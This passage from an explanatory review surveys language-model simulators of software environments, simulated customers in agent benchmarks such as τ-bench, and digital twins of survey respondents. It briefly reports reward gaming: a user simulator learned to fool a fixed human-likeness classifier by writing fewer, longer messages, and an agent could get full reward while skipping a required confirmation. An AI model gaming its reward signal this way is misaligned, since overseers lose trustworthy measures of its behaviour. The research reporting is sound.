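Training on the wrong replies made the model much worse at prediction but still produced 23 of the 26 points of improvement. All three trained copies attempted fewer impossible actions and spent far less time repeating themselves. Without the list of permitted actions, the copy trained on true replies did worst of the three. Che and colleagues used a much smaller model and simpler environments, so their experiment doesn't refute the Qwen team's explanation. But their results show that the Qwen team's comparison of the model before and after training can't establish whether better prediction caused the improvement.

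### When several fields change at once

The Qwen team's benchmark scores the reply that the agent receives. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, also tested whether language models keep track of the database behind it. They took 400 tool calls from 167 of the EnvScaler environments, where running the program gives the exact answer. For each call, the model received the full database, the call and the tool's source code. It had to write the reply and list every change to the database. Liu and colleagues applied the listed changes Δ̂ to the old state s and counted the answer as right only if the result matched the true new state s′ in every field:

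Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′.

When a call failed or only read data, so that the database should not change, the models were right 97.5 to 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when the database had to change. The table gives the percentage of new states each model got exactly right. The last column comes from a second test in which the models could reason before answering.

| Model | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | All calls with changes | The same, with reasoning |
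|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46 | 17 | 24 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 17.5 | 18 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 12 | 16 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50 | 16 | 22 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 44 | 14 | 28 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy but made little difference to the other models. Several models did better with seven or more changes than with three to six, because the larger updates were often repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar. Five unrelated changes, as in the cancelled order, are much harder, and no model got more than 4 per cent of the calls with five changes right. Some of these groups contain few calls, but results were similar in a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, where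 models got 53 to 81 per cent right for one change and 1 to 6 per cent for five.

This is partly because the test is strict. A model can't know the exact second a program will run, so it can't predict the time of a cancellation. Values of this kind occurred in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. But this doesn't explain most failures. The models often left out records that a tool creates as a side effect, such as a new entry in the activity log. They also sometimes enforced rules that weren't in the code. For example, three models rejected wildlife sightings because they treated ordinary latitudes as invalid.

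The agent often can't detect these errors. In failures with three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50 to 64 per cent of the time. For example, the agent would read "Order 4512 cancelled" while the simulated shop still had 12 mugs in stock. If a later task depended on the stock, training would penalise the agent for the simulator's mistake.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with only 4 billion parameters for this job. It got 45.3 per cent of all 400 calls right, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best large model without reasoning. But it too got only 2 per cent right on the calls with five changes.

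### Over 99 per cent in text worlds

These results seem to contradict an earlier finding. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to predict the next reply in text environments. The models produced exactly the right text 99.9 and 99.7 per cent of the time in ALFWorld, and 98.6 per cent of the time in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Accuracy was only about 71 per cent in the text adventures of TextWorld, 77 to 79 per cent in the online shop WebShop, and 49 per cent on StableToolBench, a large collection of software tools.

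Training explains much of the difference from EnvSimBench. Li and colleagues trained their models on 40,000 recorded games from ALFWorld alone, whereas the large models in EnvSimBench were tested on 167 unfamiliar systems without special training. Models without special training did much worse in ALFWorld too. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 65 per cent right without examples and 77 per cent with three. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, describes this gap between prompted and trained models as one of the field's most consistent findings.

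The two studies also scored different things. Li and colleagues checked the visible reply and whether the task was complete, while Liu and colleagues checked every field of the database. A model that wrote "Order 4512 cancelled" but did not update the stock count would pass the first test and fail the second. ALFWorld is also small, with fixed rules, and a typical action there opens a drawer or moves one object. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the simulator received a full description of the initial state, including details hidden from the agent, such as the contents of closed drawers. EnvSimBench also supplied the full state, so missing state information cannot explain its low scores.

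Even within ALFWorld, accuracy depends on the method. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports an increase from 16.8 to 76.2 per cent for a model that learned to predict the meaning of a reply without details such as object numbers. The copy that Che and colleagues trained on true replies reached 57 per cent, as judged by a language model.

High accuracy on single replies matters because errors accumulate. At 99.87 per cent per step, a run of 30 steps is completely right 96 per cent of the time. At 79 per cent, a run of only ten steps is completely right about 10 per cent of the time. But not every error spoils the task. Li and colleagues let agents work inside the simulator, repeated the same actions in the real environment, and calculated

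consistency ratio = success rate of the repeated actions / agent's normal success rate in the real environment.

With one of the two simulators, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The WebShop figure is far better than the arithmetic suggests, presumably because a wrong product in a list does no harm if the agent wasn't going to buy it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the ratio in WebShop was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results.

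An imperfect simulator can also help just before an agent takes an irreversible step. In WebShop an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 33.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61 to 65 per cent.

### Combining the two methods

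A program is a better simulator than a language model when the rules of the system are known. In EnvSimBench, language models were given the source code and still made mistakes that running the code would avoid. A language model is worth using when nobody can write the code, as with a search engine, or when developers want to vary the conditions by changing a sentence in the instructions.

A simulation can also combine the two methods. A program could keep the shop's database and apply the rules, while a language model writes the customer's emails and the product reviews. The invented search worlds were close to this, because a database fixed the facts and the language model wrote the pages around them. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both methods, lists such combinations as a promising direction. It also finds that researchers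 have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure how closely it resembles the real system.

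## Simulated users for training and testing agents

An agent learning to handle a shop's orders needs customers to practice with as well as a database, and developers usually have a language model play the customers. Such a *simulated user* represents customers in general, unlike a digital twin, which imitates one particular person.

### A hidden goal and a final check

The best-known test with simulated users is τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds conversational agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one shop task, instructions hidden from the agent tell the language model playing the user to be Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know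 both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad today and very brief.

The agent has a list of the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing its database. Davis sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools. When she has what she came for, she sends a stop signal. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle and change nothing else. It also has to tell her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The reward is

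r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise they are 0. Yao and colleagues wrote every instruction so that only one final database is correct, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. A computer can therefore score a conversation at once, however the two sides worded it.

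Because the customer's wording varies, an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Yao and colleagues measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 0.21. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25 per cent.

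The simulated customer also makes mistakes. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), annotators found at least one in 40 per cent of the shop conversations and 47 per cent of the airline ones. In 12 and 13 per cent respectively, a mistake made the agent's task impossible. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, the customer has a simulated phone, with functions such as switching off airplane mode. A program determines what the phone displays, so the language model playing the customer has less to make up. The customer made mistakes in only 16 per cent of these conversations, and made the task impossible in 6 per cent. A conversation cost about 15 cents, including 6 cents to simulate the customer.

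Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026. It adds spoken conversations and tasks that require searching a company's documents, and it corrects some of the older tasks. The spoken tasks are still scored on the final state of the database.

### What the database check misses

An agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the shop's rules but can still get the full reward. The reward also doesn't measure whether she understood the explanation or would trust the agent again. It would be 0 both for a real customer who gave up in frustration and for a contented one whose refund went to the wrong card.

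Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this by replacing the simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 participants in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, three people to a task, and then rate the agent. The participants rated 70.6 per cent of the conversations that received a reward of 0 as successful, and 33 per cent of those that received a reward of 1 as failed or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

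The automatic check and the customers catch different errors. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way can't see that the agent sent it to a gift card. The database check detects such errors, though some τ-bench tasks have faulty answer keys. But it doesn't penalize an agent for asking for the same order number three times, which the customer notices, so training on the check alone doesn't discourage this repetition.

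### Polite, patient and well informed

Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customers, with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. They compared each model's behavior with people's, using the measure

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the model does something and H is how often people do. The table applies it to four habits of GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Similarity |
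|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3 | 49.0 | 48 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 | 67 |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 | 61 |

The User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover the simulated customer's behavior: style, how much information it gives, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two cover how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people, and how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2.

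In one task, the agent asked for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation. The person answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

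Agents did better with these cooperative simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent. The models also rated the experience more generously than people did. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

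Telling the model to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite but showed no more emotion than before, and it expressed uncertainty in 13 per cent of its messages, compared with 6 per cent for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, presents simulated users prompted with detailed profiles as an effective, cheap substitute for people.

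The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing a role, since they had no real bottle to return, and an AI judge removed conversations in which they had played it carelessly. Real customers may well be less cooperative, in which case the study understates the gap.

### Underrated on hard tasks, overrated on average

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0 per cent of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two competing agents on a leaderboard could easily differ by the same amount, about nine points.

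They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated the average mismatch

ECE = Σ w_i | s_i^human − s_i^sim |,

where s_i is the agent's success rate at level i and w_i is that level's share of the human attempts. For participants in the United States, the mismatch was 15.1 percentage points. At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. At a moderate level, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 39.0 per cent with people.

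The result for the hardest tasks seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that simulated users inflated success rates. Much of the difference comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and counted it as hardest if all five attempts failed. The simulated success rate for these tasks is therefore zero, so any success with a person makes the simulator look too pessimistic. At the easiest level, all five attempts succeeded, so any failure with a person makes it look too optimistic. With only five attempts, chance also matters. An agent with a true success rate of 30 per cent fails all five about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). When Seshadri and colleagues made the simulated customer less polite and repeated the runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, and some of that movement was probably due to chance.

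Averaged over all the levels, the agent succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 45.2 per cent with people in the United States. Simulated customers therefore made the agent look better on average in both studies, though by much less in this one.

People can also be more helpful than a simulator. *UserRL* (2025) tested agents in guessing games where GPT-4o, as the user, mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Human players also gave hints, such as that an event happened in the past, but not that far back. One agent's score in a game was 0.56 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with people. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) replaced one simulated colleague with a person in 100 tasks that involved collecting facts from several people. The conversations were similar and the results were slightly better. A colleague who only has to look something up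 in a document is probably easier to imitate than an annoyed customer.

A simulated customer also represents some people better than others. The table shows Seshadri and colleagues' results for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Mismatch with simulated customers (points) | Agent's success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
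| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The differences in the agent's success rate between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, and it grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The first group were all White and the second all Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, although the analysis adjusted for education and experience with AI. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would have missed this disparity.

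Giving the simulated customer a nationality had mixed effects. Adding a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai to the instructions reduced the mismatch for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

### Customers who decide not to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested whether language models can imitate a salesperson's customers. These customers may not want anything, whereas the customer in τ-bench always wants what the instructions say. The data came from 2,790 real chats between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to find a partner for their child. In 793 of the chats, the parent eventually paid.

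Chen took 374 of these chats, stopped each at up to three points, and asked a language model to write the parent's next message. Another model then rated how close each real and simulated message was to buying, on a scale of resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). Simulated messages scored an average of 0.09 higher than the real ones for parents who later paid, and 0.40 higher for those who didn't. In one chat, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?" Among non-buyers, 25.1 per cent of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones.

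Chen then instructed the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average bias over all parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the difference between non-buyers and buyers hardly changed, because the model was now too reluctant when it simulated buyers. Chen concludes that instructions can't fix the problem, because the model can't identify which parents should lose interest.

However, even a perfect simulator would show a difference of this kind. Suppose ten parents have had the same chat. Five reply that they are busy (0) and never pay, and five ask the price (3) and do pay. The chat doesn't show which parents have lost interest, so a perfect simulator given only the chat would write each reply half the time, for an average of 1.5. That is 1.5 too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers, even though the simulator produces the two replies in the right proportions.

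Chen's result for sales pitches avoids this objection because it doesn't divide parents by what they did later. After a pitch, 45.3 per cent of real parents' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75.2 per cent of simulated parents' messages. An agent trained with these simulated parents would learn to pitch too often. The evidence comes from one service. It also covers only the next message, so it doesn't show how much the error would grow over a whole simulated conversation.

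### Language models trained to be users

A language model trained to be a helpful assistant seems poorly suited to playing an impatient customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on the human side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each user had wanted. The models learned to produce the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the real user had stopped. On unseen conversations, the resulting UserLM-8B assigned an average probability of about 23 per cent to each word fragment the users actually wrote, compared with 5 per cent for an ordinary assistant model of the same size.

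GPT-4o solved 57.4 per cent of coding and mathematics problems when UserLM-8B played the user, and 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But an assistant can also fail because the user never explains the problem properly. In Zhou and colleagues' test, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

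Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, earns

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator mentions, and termination rewards it for stopping only after it has mentioned them all. For naturalness, a small network classifies whether a person wrote the messages. When this network stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the network every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

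A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80 per cent of the requirements and fooled at least one of three detectors. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2 per cent were valid, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier user model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on task but passed the naturalness test only 10.2 per cent of the time.

Using a language model to judge realism is risky for the same reason as using a fixed network. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points to evidence that training a simulator to score well with such a judge can make it less likely to produce what real people wrote. The paper recommends starting from models that have not yet been trained as assistants, which Naous and colleagues also found to work better.

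### Practice with simulated users, tests with real ones

A simulated user that sounds human is useful for training only if the agent trained with it serves people better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with a language model prompted to act as a user, and another with the same model after further training on real users' messages. Language models that were given the user's goal scored each conversation.

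The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. A win rate of 50 per cent means no preference.

| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with user model, against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
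| Trained with user model, against trained with role-played user | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Practice with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people saw no improvement. When Suh and colleagues paired the same assistant with the user model, it scored only 72.9. The assistant trained with the user model scored 88.7 with the role-played user and 82.5 with the user model. Developers can therefore detect some of this overfitting without recruiting people, by testing an agent with a simulated user it has not practised with.

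Larger user models also produced better assistants. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant's win rate against the untrained version rose from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent when the user model grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters. When an assistant model played the user instead, making it larger had no significant effect, presumably because a stronger assistant model writes more fluently without sounding more like a real user.

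The 14-billion-parameter user model produced valid conversations only 14.1 per cent of the time in Gul and colleagues' test, but training with it still improved an assistant. A simulator can therefore be useful for training long before it is reliable enough for testing.

Role-played users can be useful too. *CollabLLM* (2025) trained an assistant by simulating how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarding replies that led to good results later. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised users' satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. Role-played users didn't help in Suh and colleagues' experiment, which may be because it used a different reward. That experiment is better evidence about which simulator to choose, because it varied nothing else.

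The benefit was largest in creative writing, where a good answer depends on what the user wants. In mathematics and coding, the two trained assistants did not differ significantly. Suh and colleagues did not test tool-using agents like those in τ-bench, where a simulated customer who gives the wrong order number can invalidate the test.

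## Simulated populations and institutions

A simulated customer in a service test talks only to the agent, but real customers also influence each other. They read reviews, copy their neighbors and leave when their friends do. To predict how a price rise or a new law would affect a town, a simulator has to represent many people and how they respond to one another.

### Rules, memories and a village of 25 agents

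Suppose a town council wants to know how many of its 100 households would sort their food waste if asked. The simulator needs a *persona* for each household, describing its members' ages, income and opinions, and a memory of what the household has seen and done. It also needs interaction rules that determine who can see whose bins. Each simulated week, every household decides whether to sort, and the simulator updates the memories. The aggregate outcome is the number of households that sort at the end.

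For decades researchers wrote each decision as a simple rule. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. If the 100 households have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first starts on its own, the second follows, and eventually all 100 sort. But if the second household has a threshold of 2 instead of 1, only the first sorts, although the average threshold barely changes. Such models are easy to inspect, but the researcher has to invent the rule.

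A language model can make the decision without one. In 2023 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues put 25 *generative agents* into a simulated village called Smallville. Each agent kept a diary of its observations in plain English. Because a whole diary was too long to use for every decision, the program scored each entry,

score = recency + importance + relevance,

and gave the language model only the entries with the highest scores. From time to time the agents also drew general conclusions from their memories and planned their days. They formed relationships and organised a party that nobody had scripted in detail. The study measured how believable people found the agents. It didn't compare the village with a real one.

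### What Simile claims

Park and his co-authors Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang later founded Simile, which sells digital twins of consumers to companies that would otherwise survey real consumers. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reports that Simile trained its model on interviews with hundreds of people, transaction logs and text from scientific journals. Park has said that the model correctly forecast eight of ten analyst questions on a simulated earnings call. Analysts ask some questions every quarter, so this result is hard to interpret without knowing how many an experienced executive would have guessed.

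In July 2026 investors valued Simile at $2 billion. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 per cent.

There are still few outside checks. The polling company Gallup, Simile's partner, compares simulated answers with those of its own panel of Americans. It says that early results for the general population were close enough to justify continuing, particularly on topics related to the original interviews, and it has promised full results later. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four experiments based on popular industry methods and answers "Not in any way we've tried". The paper was published through Verasight, a survey firm with its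 own interest in the answer.

### Two hours of interviews

Simile's founders and academic colleagues have disclosed much more in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different amounts of this material and predicted answers that the researchers had withheld.

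The table shows results on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When asked the same questions twice, people gave the same answer only 79.5 per cent of the time, so the last column gives each score divided by 79.5.

| Source of the predicted answer | Correct (%) | Relative to retest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographics only | 60.4 | 76 |
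| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2 | 95 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

A company could truthfully advertise a relative accuracy of 75 per cent for a "twin" that gives everybody the same answer. The interviews clearly improve on that baseline. They contained explicit answers to about one question in ten, and information from which the model could infer answers to another four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

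The life-story interviews helped the model predict what people would say, but not how they would divide real money in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.29 with all the material, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 when guessing that everyone would make the average choice. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions.

### The Columbia twins

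A team led from Columbia University put digital twins through a harder test, with new questions on a wide range of subjects. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which the journal *Science Advances* has since published, built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and put the same questions to the twins. For a human answer h and a twin's answer t,

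accuracy = 1 − |h − t| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The team also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
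| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, so accuracy is 0.833 in both cases, but only the twins with the full record show which person feels less in control. Accuracy measures how close the twins' answers are to the people's, and a model can score well by always answering near the middle. Correlation measures whether the twins differ from one another as the people do, and an error that all the twins share does not affect it.

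A shop therefore needs a high correlation to decide which customers to contact first, and an accurate average answer to estimate how many will buy. The twins offer limited help with either. A correlation of 0.197 means that they account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error to expect from asking eight to ten people. A survey of real people becomes more precise as more of them answer, but going from 400 twins to 400,000 doesn't remove an error that they all share.

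Some of the difficulty comes from people rather than from language models. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people's answers. Without any answers to the new question, the twins matched the correlation of this model trained on about 180 people's answers. They could therefore be useful for choosing which questions are worth surveying people about.

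### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five ways in which the twins misrepresented people:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- They relied on stereotypes. A twin with the full record answered much like one that had only the person's age, sex, income, politics and other demographics.
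- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- They had opinions of their own. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more willing to let an algorithm decide whom to hire.
- They were too rational and knew too much. On questions with a correct answer they tended to show perfect knowledge, and they did not fall for some tricks of presentation that sway real shoppers.

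The study mainly used GPT-4.1. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, but the results with Claude Opus 5.5 are more encouraging. Park and colleagues found that a twin given a person's interview and survey answers agreed with that person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, so it was no longer mostly a copy of the generic model. Adding those answers also roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured, but not excessive rationality. However, their survey questions covered attitudes much like those in the interviews, while the Columbia studies asked about new situations, so the newer result may be due as much to easier questions as to a better model.

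The remaining uniformity can matter a great deal when people influence each other. In Park and colleagues' best simulation without extra training, answers varied 87 per cent as much as people's. If the 100 households' thresholds were compressed to the same degree around their average of 49.5, the lowest would rise from 0 to about 6. No household would start sorting, so the simulator would predict that none sort when in fact all 100 would.

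### Predicting the results of experiments

Twins are better at predicting how a change of wording or circumstances shifts the average answer. Park and colleagues repeated five experiments in which different groups read different versions of a story, for example one in which somebody caused harm on purpose. The sizes of the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92. Five experiments are very few, but in 2024 Luke Hewitt and his colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85.

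This is compatible with the poor results for individuals. An experiment compares two group averages, so errors about particular people largely cancel, and so does any bias that affects both groups equally. A company with 20 possible messages could sensibly use a simulator to choose five for a real trial.

The simulator shouldn't be used to decide how large a trial must be. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who relied on such an estimate would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. In one experiment, simulations based on demographics showed a significant effect when the real one was close to zero.

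### Groups that match only on average

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) simulated an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a repeated game with their neighbors in a network, rather than answering alone as in a survey. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. Two neighbors who both cooperated earned 7 points each, and two who both defected earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing.

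The team tried nine language models and continued with Llama 4, whose overall level of cooperation was closest to the human one. Cooperation among the simulated players fell at first and then stabilised, as it did among people. On a regular grid, the simulated players cooperated 29 per cent of the time and human players 37 per cent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team picked the best of nine models by the same measure.

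The individual players were much less realistic. On the grid, their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.17 for people. After defecting, simulated players on the grid also became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones but did not correct how the simulated players reacted to their neighbors.

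A simulation can match a population's average behaviour and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. For example, a town where 40 people always cooperate and 60 never do has the same cooperation rate as a town where all 100 people cooperate at random 40 per cent of the time. If both towns exclude anyone who defects ten times in a row, the first loses 60 people and its cooperation rate rises to 100 per cent. In the second, the chance of ten defections in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, so almost nothing changes. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore think that matching the overall outcome may be enough for a limited forecast under similar conditions, but not for designing interventions.

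*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) put 12 smaller models through five kinds of social experiment. In one, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each player, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically start by contributing about half their points and give less as the game goes on. Eight of the 11 models with complete results matched the human level in the first round, but none matched it in the tenth, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple hand-written rule that has players contribute if others do reproduced the human decline.

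Small details of presentation also changed the results. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, one model's cooperation rate in a two-player game fell by 58 percentage points. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the benchmark doesn't establish how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would behave. It does show that a result from a society simulated with one model may not hold with another model, or even with the same model when the actions are listed in a different order.

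### People respond to the policy and to the forecast

A simulator can reproduce everything people did in the past and still fail when the rules change. Take a shop that sells 100 mugs a week at $19, or $7,600 worth every four weeks. Whenever it has held a surprise sale at $15, it has sold 150 that week. A simulator that learned from these records would predict that a sale in every fourth week brings in

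300 × $19 + 150 × $15 = $7,950.

But customers soon notice the schedule. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people who would have bought a mug in each ordinary week now wait for the sale. The shop sells 180 mugs at full price and 270 at the sale price, for a total of $7,470. It loses $130 instead of gaining the $350 that the simulator predicted.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data depend partly on what people expected at the time, and that a new government policy changes those expectations. This became known as the *Lucas critique*. Language models might handle this problem better than a formula fitted to past sales data, because a simulated customer who has read about a store's monthly sale can decide to wait for it. The simulator still has to predict roughly how many customers will wait.

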